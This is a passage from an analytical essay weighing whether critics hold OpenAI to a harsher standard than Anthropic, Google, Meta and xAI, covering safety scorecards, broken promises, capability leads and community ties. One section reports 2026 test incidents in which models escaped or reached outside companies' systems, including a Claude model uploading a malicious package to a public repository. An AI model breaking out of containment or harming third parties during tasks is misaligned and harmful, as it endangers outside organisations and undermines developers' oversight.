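The panel was harder on Anthropic over military work. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans on military uses of their AI, but the institute itself says the reviewers explicitly weighed this only for Anthropic. They criticised its "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to an American strike on a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab. The reported link was a reason to look at Anthropic more closely, but it doesn't explain why the other three companies' reversals shouldn't count.

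These two inconsistencies push in opposite directions, and neither is specific to OpenAI.

#### Shared sources

The scorecards agree partly because their makers share material. The Future of Life Institute takes its criteria for frameworks from SaferAI, which also supplied evidence, and uses AI Lab Watch's record of companies' safety research. SaferAI also rated a framework it had helped write, that of the Emirati company G42, which came third, just behind OpenAI's. The four scorecards that rank OpenAI in the top three are therefore somewhat less convincing than four fully independent ones would be.

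Testing the models directly can reduce the role of opinion, since a reviewer's grudge can't change the score. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index of this kind on 1 December. It combines four public tests with a new one that tries common tricks for getting past a model's refusals, and it gives higher scores to models that turn down harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. But a model that refuses reliably could still come from a company that publishes its safety reports late, so the index can replace only a small part of what the panels do.

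### How much criticism each company gets

The people who make scorecards are unusually careful critics. They publish their criteria, so readers could easily tell if they marked OpenAI down for something they forgave at Google. Their fairness is good evidence about their own verdicts, but weaker evidence about the verdicts of columnists or forum users who never compare companies.

Scorecards also can't show whether OpenAI gets too much attention, because they give every company the same number of rows. None of the four scorecards counts articles, forum posts, protests or open letters. A useful count would need a fixed list of critics and publications, chosen before anyone looked at the results. It would also need to adjust for how many models each company released and how many people used them, since a company with more products gives its critics more to write about. Without such a count,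 the only evidence of how much attention each company gets is examples, which people can choose to support either side.

Some of the reports do suggest special attention to OpenAI. *OpenAI Report Card*, from autumn 2026, grades only OpenAI, on how well it kept the agreement that let it restructure in October 2025. There is good reason to leave out the other developers, since the agreement, made with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, binds only OpenAI. The report's complaint about the board is also substantial, because nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sit on the board of the business they are meant to oversee.

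The report card is less fair about how OpenAI appointed one of those two. The agreement gave the foundation a year to add a director who was not on the company's board. About six weeks before the deadline, the foundation chose Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher. The report card says this "just barely" met the requirement and suggests the choice was a publicity move. But the appointment was on time, and Christiano is the kind of director safety critics had been asking for.

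Press coverage of the scorecards gives mixed evidence on whether OpenAI was treated more harshly. When SaferAI published its first ratings, the summary of *Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Says* (Chow, 2024) named OpenAI, Meta and xAI as its examples of inadequate companies and left out Google and Anthropic. OpenAI was probably included because it is famous. In 2026, however, Anthropic got the worst headline, although it ranked first in the Future of Life Institute's index. *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026), an article about the index, opened with the bombing in Minab, which killed around 120 girls. Dario Amodei had told Bloomberg that he did not know how the military had used Anthropic's system, but that such a use would not cross the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

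Organised protests haven't targeted only OpenAI either. PauseAI's planned protest and the British lawmakers' open letter in 2025 both targeted Google. The campaign against OpenAI's restructuring involved more organisations and lasted longer, but no other developer was trying to take control from a charity. Even so, OpenAI may well get more criticism in total than any other developer.

### Models that broke into outside systems

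In the summer of 2026, four of the five developers had similar accidents within about three months, when their models got into other organisations' computer systems during tests. These accidents are the closest thing to an experiment on whether the critics judged developers by the same standard.

OpenAI's case became public first. On 22 July the Guardian reported OpenAI's account of how its models had broken into Hugging Face, and called the break-in unprecedented in its headline. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September and described them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and the Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems. Meta and Google confirmed the reports.

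#### Severity and disclosure

The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents involved different failures. OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment that should have contained them. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation, but had mistakenly left the tests connected to the internet. An escape is better evidence of what a model can do against a barrier, while a test with no barrier is better evidence of the company's carelessness.

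Anthropic blamed its models as well as the setup, judging that they had discounted signs that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where strangers might have installed it. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. British government testers reported a further incident outside those four.

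It is hard to argue that OpenAI's conduct was clearly the worst of the four. Its models defeated a barrier, but Anthropic disclosed more incidents, and Google's model reached more companies than OpenAI's models are known to have reached. OpenAI and Anthropic both let outsiders learn something about what happened. OpenAI had METR and Redwood Research investigate, while Anthropic published a critical assessment it wrote itself.

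#### The response

OpenAI drew the first and probably the loudest criticism. *OpenAI Report Card* recalls an "uproar" over its safety practices, and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project repeated his accusation about SB 53. This is partly because OpenAI's incident came first. A break-in by an AI model was startling in July but familiar by September, so Google would probably have drawn less criticism even if everyone had judged it by the same standard.

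To show that Johnston was being unfair, OpenAI's defenders would need to find an incident at Anthropic, Meta or Google that appeared to break a rule in that company's own framework, and evidence that he ignored it. The loud reaction in July doesn't show that he was unfair.

Some of the later criticism, such as Jacob Coxon's when he left Anthropic, covered both OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Commission has also reportedly treated the two alike. By mid-October it had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Some lawyers think that the AI Act's research exemption puts such tests outside the Commission's authority. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as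 that month.

The reported plan does not mention Meta or Google. The Commission may have good reasons for leaving them out, such as less serious incidents or satisfactory answers, but it has not given them publicly. If it has none, Anthropic would have the same grievance as OpenAI. The Commission is also a regulator enforcing a law, so its choices are weak evidence of whether campaigners and forum writers are fair.

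The Future of Life Institute's next grades will provide a better test, because the same panel of reviewers will judge four companies for much the same failure. The panel's July grades were based on evidence up to 3 June, before any of these incidents became public.

### The case against trusting Anthropic

Critics on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum have argued for years that Anthropic is less trustworthy than it appears. The complaint goes back at least to March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on many tests. Some forum users felt misled because they had understood that Anthropic would stay close to the frontier without pushing it forward.

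Critics now cite Anthropic's weakened security standard, its severance agreements, and its conduct over SB 1047, the RAISE Act and European rules, in addition to its broken pause commitment.

These grievances vary in strength. Anyone can compare the dated versions of the security standard, but the story about private lobbying in Europe rests on unnamed sources. The broken pause commitment is the best supported. Mowshowitz wrote that many people had relied on Anthropic's promises when making important decisions.

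The critics say much the same thing about Anthropic and OpenAI, that their leaders make reassuring promises and then act like those of any other company under pressure. Sometimes the same person makes this criticism of both, as Mowshowitz did about OpenAI's letter on SB 53 and Anthropic's pause commitment.

Mowshowitz also judged Anthropic's broken promise separately from the quality of the policy that replaced it. He wrote one essay on what Anthropic had gone back on, then another that assessed the new policy as if it were a fresh document. He was similarly even-handed that November about OpenAI's arrangement with outside assessors.

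## Whether OpenAI's promises justified a stricter standard

Some critics might admit to being harder on OpenAI and say they had a good reason, because the company had promised more than its rivals. Their argument would go like this:

1. OpenAI made promises that its rivals did not.
2. A promise creates a duty that companies which never promised do not have.
3. Critics may hold a company to the duties it has taken on.

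If all of this is true, critics can judge OpenAI more harshly than Google or Meta for the same act without applying a double standard, provided OpenAI had promised not to do it.

### What OpenAI promised

In April 2018, when it was still purely a nonprofit, OpenAI published a Charter on how it would pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI worried that developers close to AGI would race each other and leave no time for safety precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details case by case, but said it might typically do this once the other project had "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

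OpenAI also wrote in the Charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary has to put someone else's interests first. The company expected to need substantial resources, but said it would always try to minimise conflicts of interest that could compromise broad benefit.

When OpenAI added a for-profit arm in 2019, it capped investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the first round. The arm's operating agreement put the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit. In early 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited both the cap and the pledge to assist a rival as ways of aligning the company's incentives with a good outcome. OpenAI explained that without a cap, it might be tempted to deploy something catastrophically dangerous for the money. The company was therefore using these promises to persuade people to trust it.

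In July 2023, OpenAI promised its new Superalignment team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for research on controlling superhuman AI.

### What became of the promises

OpenAI is not publicly known to have ever stopped competing with a rival under the Charter. The pledge was still on its website in June 2026, although some reports described it as gone. Altman (2026) did not repeat it in *Our principles*. He expected that OpenAI would sometimes need to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems before going further, but that is a prediction, not a commitment.

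It would be hard to prove that OpenAI broke the original pledge either, because OpenAI decides whether a rival is safety-conscious and close to AGI. Anthropic is the obvious candidate because it has come first in all four editions of the Future of Life Institute's safety index. But OpenAI would have to conclude that Anthropic was about to beat it to AGI, which no company wants to admit. In the same 2026 statement, Altman promised openness about "when, how, and why our operating principles change". By that standard, OpenAI should say whether the pledge still applies.

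The restructuring completed on 28 October 2025 changed the duty to humanity more clearly. OpenAI removed the caps on investors' returns. Directors of the new public benefit corporation must balance the mission against shareholders' interests, whereas the old agreement put the mission first. But under OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the directors may consider only the mission when deciding safety and security matters, and a committee of the nonprofit's board can stop the release of a model.

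On paper, OpenAI kept the part of the duty that matters most for catastrophic risk, but it gave up the cap it had offered in 2023 as a reason to trust the company. Nolan (2025), in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*, noted that Microsoft appeared to have won substantial concessions. Under the deal, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology covered models built after AGI, which OpenAI had earlier said it would exclude from such licences.

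No court has decided whether any of this broke OpenAI's founding promises, because the judge dismissed Musk's claim of breach of charitable trust as filed too late, according to Fortune (2026).

The change to OpenAI's mission statement got a lot of attention but is weaker evidence. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) linked the loss of the word "safely" to the restructuring. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) traced the wording through the nonprofit's tax filings. Older versions referred to AI that safely benefits humanity, free from a need to generate financial returns. In the filing for 2024, OpenAI cut this to one sentence about ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity".

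That sentence is almost the same as the mission in the 2018 Charter, which didn't contain the word "safely" either, but the Charter also had a separate section on safety, which the tax filing lacks. Still, OpenAI had publicly described its mission in roughly these words for years, so the new filing doesn't show that it had recently stopped caring about safety. A mission statement is also too vague to count as a specific promise.

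The computing pledge specified a number, so it should have been easier to check. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people familiar with the Superalignment team, all of whom said it never got close to 20 percent. The team had a normal quarterly budget, and OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down its requests for more chips. Most of the sources said the problem got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, though one said it had existed from the start. OpenAI dissolved the team, then about 25 people, less than a year after announcing it.

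OpenAI never told the team how it would calculate the 20 percent, according to one of Kahn's sources. It could have meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or very little until a large amount in the final year. The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still keep its promise under the last interpretation. Doing so might take only a small share of its current computing power. If the company now has ten times the computing power it had secured by July 2023, 20 percent of the earlier amount is 2 percent of what it has today.

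OpenAI later told US senators that it had committed the computing power to "AI safety", a broader category than controlling superintelligence. It is not known to have published figures showing how much it has used for either purpose. The fairest verdict is that OpenAI failed the team it made the pledge to, and has given nobody a way to check whether it is keeping the pledge elsewhere.

### When a promise stops binding

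Philosophers disagree about why people should keep promises, and their answers affect who may complain about a broken one. Scanlon (1998), in *Promising*, describes two kinds of explanation. Many philosophers see promising as a social practice whose rules people should follow because the practice is useful or because fairness requires it. Others think breaking a promise directly wrongs the person whose expectations it disappoints.

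If promising is a useful practice, any member of the public has some reason to object when a powerful company breaks its word. But people who relied on the promise have the strongest complaints if breaking it is wrong because it disappoints expectations. The clearest example is Jan Leike, who co-led the Superalignment team and wrote when he resigned that it had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for computing power. A forum user who never expected OpenAI to keep the pledge has a weaker complaint, but can still accurately report that OpenAI broke it.

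According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008), a promise creates a duty only to the person promised, unlike the duty not to harm others, which is owed to everyone. The person promised can normally release the one who made the promise. But OpenAI said that its duty was to humanity, which can't collectively agree to release it. The attorneys general, who oversee charities on the public's behalf, came closest to doing so when they accepted the restructuring, but their agreement did not release OpenAI from the computing pledge.

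The Victorian philosopher Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, considered promises to people who are dead or out of reach and so can't grant a release. He observed that people disagree about whether a large change in circumstances ends the duty to keep such a promise. He thought most people would try to do what the recipient would have wanted, though this makes the duty very vague. But he also thought that someone who promises a particular means to an end is normally still bound after deciding that the means won't work. To cancel a specific pledge, OpenAI therefore needs to show that something important changed, not merely say that it has found a better way to benefit humanity.

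Riedener and Schwind offer a more precise test in *The Point of Promises*. They argue that a promise has a "point", which is the reason the promisor gives the other person, openly or by implication, for doing what was promised. The promise strengthens that reason and turns it into a duty. If the reason disappears, so does the duty. For example, if a musician promises a neighbour not to play on Sundays and the neighbour gradually goes deaf, the musician's duty weakens as the neighbour's hearing gets worse.

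By this test, OpenAI's promises mostly still bind it:

- **Assisting a rival.** OpenAI's stated reason was that a race could leave no time for safety precautions. Developers are still racing.
- **Capping investors' returns.** The reason was to remove the temptation to take catastrophic risks for money. There is far more money to be made from AI now than in 2019, so the reason has become stronger.
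- **Reserving computing power.** OpenAI said that nobody knew how to control a superintelligent AI. That remains true.

Riedener and Schwind also allow substitutes for what was promised. If someone promises to wear a red jacket so that a friend can find them in a crowd, an equally visible yellow coat will generally do, as long as they tell the friend. But the substitute must serve the promise's purpose at least as well, and it is often hard to say that a very different kind of help does.

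OpenAI has supported alignment research in other ways, announcing a $7.5 million grant to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent research created by the UK AI Security Institute. In the same announcement, it argued that companies like itself are uniquely placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power. If so, a grant to outsiders is a poor substitute for giving computing power to its own researchers. More alignment work by OpenAI's other teams could be a good substitute, but outsiders would need to know how much there was.

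OpenAI's best defence of the restructuring is that keeping the old promise would have defeated its purpose. AI turned out to need enormous investment, and some investors disliked the nonprofit's control. If OpenAI had run out of money, less careful companies might have built AGI first, and humanity would have gained nothing from the profit cap. Anthropic gave much the same reason for dropping its pause commitment. The argument is serious, but OpenAI foresaw in 2018 that it would need substantial resources. It made the promise anyway, and later used the cap to reassure people about what it might do for money.

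### What other developers promised

Like OpenAI, Google had made public promises about AI. In June 2018, after thousands of employees objected to its work on a Pentagon drone project, Google published AI principles that included pledges not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed both pledges in February 2025. In a blog post explaining the change, Google executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead AI development.

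Google's 2018 pledge not to develop AI weapons was softer than OpenAI's "we commit", because Google said it was willing to adapt its approach as it learned. Google cited competition when it dropped the pledge, but competition doesn't make AI weapons less dangerous, so the reason for the pledge remains. Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch criticised Google for the change. People who campaign about extinction from AI write less about weapons, but if they condemn OpenAI for breaking its word, they should be willing to condemn Google too.

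DeepMind's founders also obtained promises when Google bought the company in 2014, including an ethics board and a ban on military use of their technology. Google never published the board's membership. DeepMind spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, and the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had refused. These promises differ from the Charter because Google made them privately to a few people, who could release Google from them. Hassabis more or less released Google from the ban on military use when he co-wrote the 2025 blog post.

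xAI is a closer match for the restructuring. Musk set it up in 2023 as a benefit corporation. CNBC reported in August 2025 that it had dropped that status by May 2024, when Musk was already suing OpenAI for putting profit before its mission. xAI had never been a charity and had not spent years telling people that its structure made it safe, so it had less to go back on. Its change also went largely unnoticed for more than a year.

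OpenAI did make promises that its rivals did not, but its rivals also made promises of their own. No other developer promised to help a competitor reach AGI or reserved a stated share of its computing power for alignment. But Anthropic's policy was better known for its commitment to pause than any policy of OpenAI's. A critic who cares about promises should be hardest on OpenAI over its restructuring, on Anthropic over pausing and on Google over weapons.

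### Which criticisms depend on a promise

Promises can justify a stricter judgement only about the thing promised. The table sorts the main complaints against OpenAI by what they rest on.

| Complaint about OpenAI | What it rests on | Who else it could apply to |
|---|---|---|
| Restructuring | The Charter and the nonprofit's legal duty | No other developer was a charity |
| Too little computing power for alignment | The 2023 pledge | Nobody, as a broken promise; every developer, as a complaint about priorities |
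| Missing or late safety reports | White House and Seoul commitments | The other four, though xAI made only the Seoul promise |
| Safeguards missing for GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI's own framework, backed by SB 53 | Any large developer that breaks its own framework |
| Short access for outside testers | The need to find dangers before release | Every developer |
| Opposition to SB 1047 | Altman's call for regulation, which was an opinion and not a promise | Google and Meta, for opposing the bill |
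| Subpoenas to nonprofits | Fair treatment of critics | Every developer |
| The Hugging Face break-in | The duty not to harm others | Anthropic, Google and Meta, for similar incidents |

Only the complaints about the restructuring and the computing pledge rest on promises that OpenAI alone had made. OpenAI never promised outsiders a particular number of days for testing, for example, so a critic who finds a one-week test reckless at OpenAI but acceptable at Anthropic can't justify the difference by citing OpenAI's Charter.

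Some critics would reply that a company that has broken one promise deserves less benefit of the doubt elsewhere. That is reasonable when the company asks people to take its word for something, such as how it fixed a flaw in a model's safeguards. But a broken promise doesn't make a lapse that can be checked against dates, such as a report published 23 days late, any worse than the same delay at Google.

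### Whether strictness rewards silence

The strongest objection to judging companies by their promises is that it discourages them from making any. Critics have more to quote against a company that publishes detailed commitments and alarming test results than against one that publishes nothing. Nathan Calvin of Encode made this point in February 2026, when Google released its Deep Think upgrade without safety results. He wrote that there are "really bad incentives if companies that do nothing get a free pass" while companies that disclose risks get scrutiny. He called that scrutiny appropriate, so he was asking for more criticism of Google, not less criticism of other companies.

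Public statements can carry legal risks too. In September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down AI. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they built their complaint from the companies' public statements, including Dario Amodei's remark that coordinating on the pace of AI would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for one. These are only allegations, and a company can generally decide on its own to stop competing. But a lawyer who had read the complaint would probably advise a company against promising, as OpenAI did in 2018, to make agreements with rivals about when to stop.

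#### A simple model of the incentive

The strength of the incentive to avoid promises depends on how critics treat companies that made none. Suppose a company gains 3 points of goodwill by making a promise and loses 10 if it later does what it promised not to do. A company that does the same thing without having promised loses 4. If the chance of doing it is *p* in either case, a company that promises loses 10*p* − 3 points on average, while one that stays silent loses 4*p*. Promising is therefore the better choice when *p* is below 50 percent.

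Now suppose that critics don't penalize a company for staying silent. Promising is then the better choice only when *p*, the company's estimate of its chance of failing, is below 30 percent. A company that puts that chance at 40 percent would have promised when critics penalized silence, but now it says nothing.

The numbers are invented, but they show that punishing broken promises mainly discourages promises that a company is likely to break. That may be a good thing, because people rely on promises. Excusing companies that promised nothing does more damage, because it also discourages promises that a company would probably have kept. The model leaves out the possibility that making a promise improves a company's behavior. If it does, losing those promises is even worse.

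#### Praising disclosure and faulting its contents

Critics can reduce the problem by giving developers credit for publishing a report even when they dislike its contents. In his essay on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Zvi Mowshowitz was glad that Google had run its safety tests and published a short summary, which he called "way better than nothing". He still found so little detail unacceptable for a possible frontier model, and he criticized the missing results for Deep Think more harshly.

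A careful reader will notice the difference in tone, but a company's communications staff may only count hostile articles. They could reasonably conclude that publishing a full report draws many more complaints than not publishing one. Critics can't prevent this entirely, but they can at least complain about a missing report as prominently as they would about a bad one. Many of them did so over Gemini 2.5 Pro.

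#### A minimum standard for everyone

Critics can also apply some requirements, such as a safety report on the day of release, to every frontier developer, whatever it has promised. Such requirements are why the penalty for silence in the model above is 4 points instead of zero.

The difficulty is agreeing on a minimum standard. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, offered a starting point for shared safety standards. A common standard would help with the incentive problem, and OpenAI deserves some credit for suggesting one. But a developer that helps write the minimum has an interest in setting it at a level it already meets.

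#### Making the minimum a law

A law can stop companies from avoiding criticism by staying silent about safety. SB 53, for instance, requires large developers to publish a safety framework.

However, SB 53 leaves part of the problem in place, because companies still write their own frameworks and can keep them vague. If OpenAI had written only that it would take "appropriate measures", the Midas Project would have had little to accuse it of over GPT-5.3-Codex. To remove the advantage of vagueness, legislators would have to specify some safeguards themselves, and they might choose the wrong ones, as Anthropic warned during the debate over SB 1047.

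## Whether OpenAI's lead and the trust placed in it justified closer scrutiny

Critics can also give reasons other than OpenAI's promises for watching it more closely than its rivals. Since 2023, it has usually had the most capable public model or one close to it, and it runs the most popular chatbot. A mistake by such a company can do more harm than the same mistake by a smaller one, and its pace pushes others to hurry. Many critics also belonged to a community that had funded OpenAI, sent people to work there and vouched for it, which arguably gave them a duty to check up on it.

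### When OpenAI had the best model

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped this index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI.

Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in early 2024. The lead then changed 17 times in about two and a half years, and the median model held it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. But that count includes times when OpenAI replaced its own model, such as o3 with o3-pro. The table shows the main times the lead passed from one company to another.

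| From | Top model | Company |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI |
| Early 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | OpenAI |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google |
| April 2025 | o3 | OpenAI |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5, narrowly | Anthropic |
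| Autumn 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly tied | Anthropic and OpenAI |

OpenAI led for nearly all of the 21 months from September 2024 to June 2026, when many of the disputes about safety reports and frameworks took place. Google led twice, for about three weeks each time. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first of 147 models when Google released it, according to Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro*, and has since fallen to 55th of 240.

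OpenAI's margins were small, though. Epoch AI estimates that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, a gap equal to about seven weeks of progress at that rate. The Claude model was still ahead on software engineering, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

Leads this small can also disappear when Epoch updates its scores. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had beaten GPT-5.5 Pro by one point, giving Anthropic its first lead since 2024. Epoch's later figures put GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3 points, and each model's uncertainty range is more than 11 points wide.

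By November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were tied for the lead. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither model did Epoch's own work to the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

A general index also doesn't show which developer is closest to a particular danger. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 major organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities that June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. Defenders were using the model to find and fix these flaws, but attackers would want the same ability. A critic worried mainly about cyberattacks had at least as much reason to watch Anthropic as OpenAI that spring.

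### The lead in users

OpenAI's lead in users has lasted longer. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users within a year of its launch in November 2022, and 1.2 billion by late September 2026, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*.

Comparing companies is harder because OpenAI reports weekly users, while Google and Meta report monthly users, which gives a higher number for the same amount of use. In May 2026, the analytics firm Sensor Tower used one method to estimate monthly users for several apps: about 1.1 billion for ChatGPT, 662 million for Gemini and 245 million for Claude. Google's own figure for Gemini that month was 900 million, and by October it was a billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

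By Meta's count, Meta AI reached a billion monthly users in May 2025, before ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users. But Meta builds its assistant into WhatsApp and Instagram, so some of those people may barely have noticed they were using it. xAI's Grok had 117 million monthly users in March 2026.

ChatGPT's share among chatbot apps fell from 69.1 percent in January 2025 to 45.3 percent a year later, while Gemini's rose from 14.7 to 25.2 percent, according to estimates by the data firm Apptopia reported in Fortune (2026). But the number of people using ChatGPT kept growing. If a chatbot gives one user in a million dangerous medical advice, the number of people harmed depends on how many users it has, not on its market share. For harms of this kind, critics have as much reason to watch OpenAI now as they did in 2023.

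User numbers matter less for the severe risks that most safety critics write about. A terrorist needs access to only one sufficiently capable model, and Anthropic's 245 million users are more than enough to include a few dangerous people. A model that escapes its developer's control could cause severe harm even if it had no users.

### What a lead can justify

It makes sense for critics with limited time to start with the company whose models could do the most damage. From March 2023 to early 2024, that was clearly OpenAI, which had the best model and the most popular chatbot. The case for focusing on OpenAI was weaker in 2025, when it was usually ahead but Google was never far behind. The capability argument now applies equally to Anthropic, so a critic who used it in 2023 should read Anthropic's system cards as closely as OpenAI's.

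OpenAI also influenced how fast its rivals moved. According to the journalist Karen Hao's history of the company, Google's leaders declined to put their resources behind one giant language model until ChatGPT scared them into declaring a "code red". Meta's leaders had also been uninterested. If Hao is right, OpenAI's decisions mattered more than those of a company that only followed others.

But some of the people responsible for that early lead now run Anthropic. Dario Amodei co-led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI. According to Hao, Amodei argued for scaling up language models as fast as possible but not releasing them immediately. Supporters of this strategy thought someone else would soon build such models anyway, and that getting ahead would give OpenAI time to make them safe. Hao doubts anyone else was ready to spend so much. Critics who blame OpenAI for starting the race therefore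 need to blame several of Anthropic's founders too.

None of this justifies judging OpenAI more harshly than another developer for the same act. Leaving out a safety report is worse when the model is the best in the world, but that applied to Google when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. Someone who judges OpenAI severely because it is usually ahead, but excuses Google in a month when Google is ahead, is acting on dislike of OpenAI rather than concern about danger.

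Focusing on the leader can also leave critics too little time to scrutinize other companies. Meta's Muse Spark scored 154.6 on Epoch's index in April 2026, when the leading model had 157.9. At a rate of improvement of 14 points a year, Meta was about three months behind. xAI's Grok 4.3 Beta scored 148.9 that month, which put it about eight months behind. These are rough estimates, but they suggest that within a year, a less careful company's model will probably be able to do anything dangerous that a leading model can do now. Critics who wait until then to examine how xAI tests its models will be starting very late.

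### The community's stake in OpenAI

The argument from trust concerns effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, and the overlapping group of people who have worried about AI the longest. Many of OpenAI's critics come from these groups, as did some of its early supporters.

#### The $30 million grant

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to the movement, recommended granting OpenAI $10 million a year for three years. Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the foundation, joined OpenAI's board and shared responsibility with another director for overseeing its safety and governance work. He planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and encourage research on alignment and policy.

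Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit of its grant to OpenAI to come from the partnership rather than from the research it funded. It considered OpenAI and DeepMind the two organisations most worth being close to, because both did leading research and were openly trying to build transformative AI. It thought working with one of them might make AI safety a more respectable field and give the foundation some influence if powerful AI arrived early. It also judged that OpenAI's leaders shared its values, although it had disagreed with their early emphasis on distributing AI widely.

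Open Philanthropy disclosed that it had close personal ties to OpenAI. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, then researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The foundation deserves credit for disclosing this, but a reader might still have wondered how easily Karnofsky could oversee his housemates' work.

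Within weeks of Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, Hoffman (2017) argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that OpenAI was mainly getting an endorsement. He reasoned that if OpenAI did not need the money, it must have wanted something else, most obviously the foundation's public backing for it as a safety project. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

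People later argued about whether the money had helped OpenAI succeed. One forum commenter, who had looked back at messages from the time and talked to Karnofsky, gave effectively no credence to the idea that OpenAI had needed it to get started. The commenter thought OpenAI would probably have raised money and created its for-profit arm sooner.

Another commenter was less sure, because research of this kind is partly luck. The commenter compared it to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1 percent chance of being a breakthrough. For an organization with no other money, a $30 million grant would buy 30 draws and a 26 percent chance of at least one breakthrough. If OpenAI already had $100 million, the grant would have raised its chance from 63 to 73 percent. If the $1 billion that its first backers had talked about was really available, the grant would have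 made almost no difference.

The people who recommended OpenAI had some duty to check on it, even if the money that came with their endorsement had no effect, because an endorsement can itself mislead people.

#### Jobs and friendships

The movement also sent people to OpenAI. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good through their careers, listed jobs there and at Anthropic on a board it described as "handpicked". The listings included IT support and product engineering as well as safety research. One critic complained privately that applicants got no warning about the companies' records. Nine months later, after 80,000 Hours had removed only one of the disputed listings, the critic published the complaint.

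Another forum user replied that worried employees with little power could still keep track of what a company was doing, influence the colleagues they had lunch with, and blow the whistle if necessary. The critic agreed that whistleblowing would be valuable, but asked when it would start.

Some effective altruists wanted their movement to distance itself from AI companies. A commenter replying to a forum post by Akash urged the movement's members to set aside their "all-too-close ties to the AI industry" and to treat companies including DeepMind and OpenAI as a danger.

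#### Who had the duty, and to do what

The trust argument applies only to people who helped or recommended OpenAI. Open Philanthropy had one of its own people on the board, so it had both a duty to check on the company and an unusually good chance to do so. A legislator who had never vouched for OpenAI had no such special duty.

The trust placed in OpenAI also supports closer attention but not harsher judgement. Someone who has recommended a restaurant to all their friends should warn them when it fails a hygiene inspection. They have less reason to warn anyone about a restaurant they never recommended, but the same hygiene failure would be just as bad there.

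Critics who rely on this argument should have paid more attention to DeepMind as well, since Open Philanthropy put the two laboratories in the same class. Habryka of LessWrong wrote that the community played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The argument gives critics much less reason to watch Meta or xAI. That may explain why some of them wrote less about those companies, but it does little to show which developer is most dangerous.

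### The comparison with FTX

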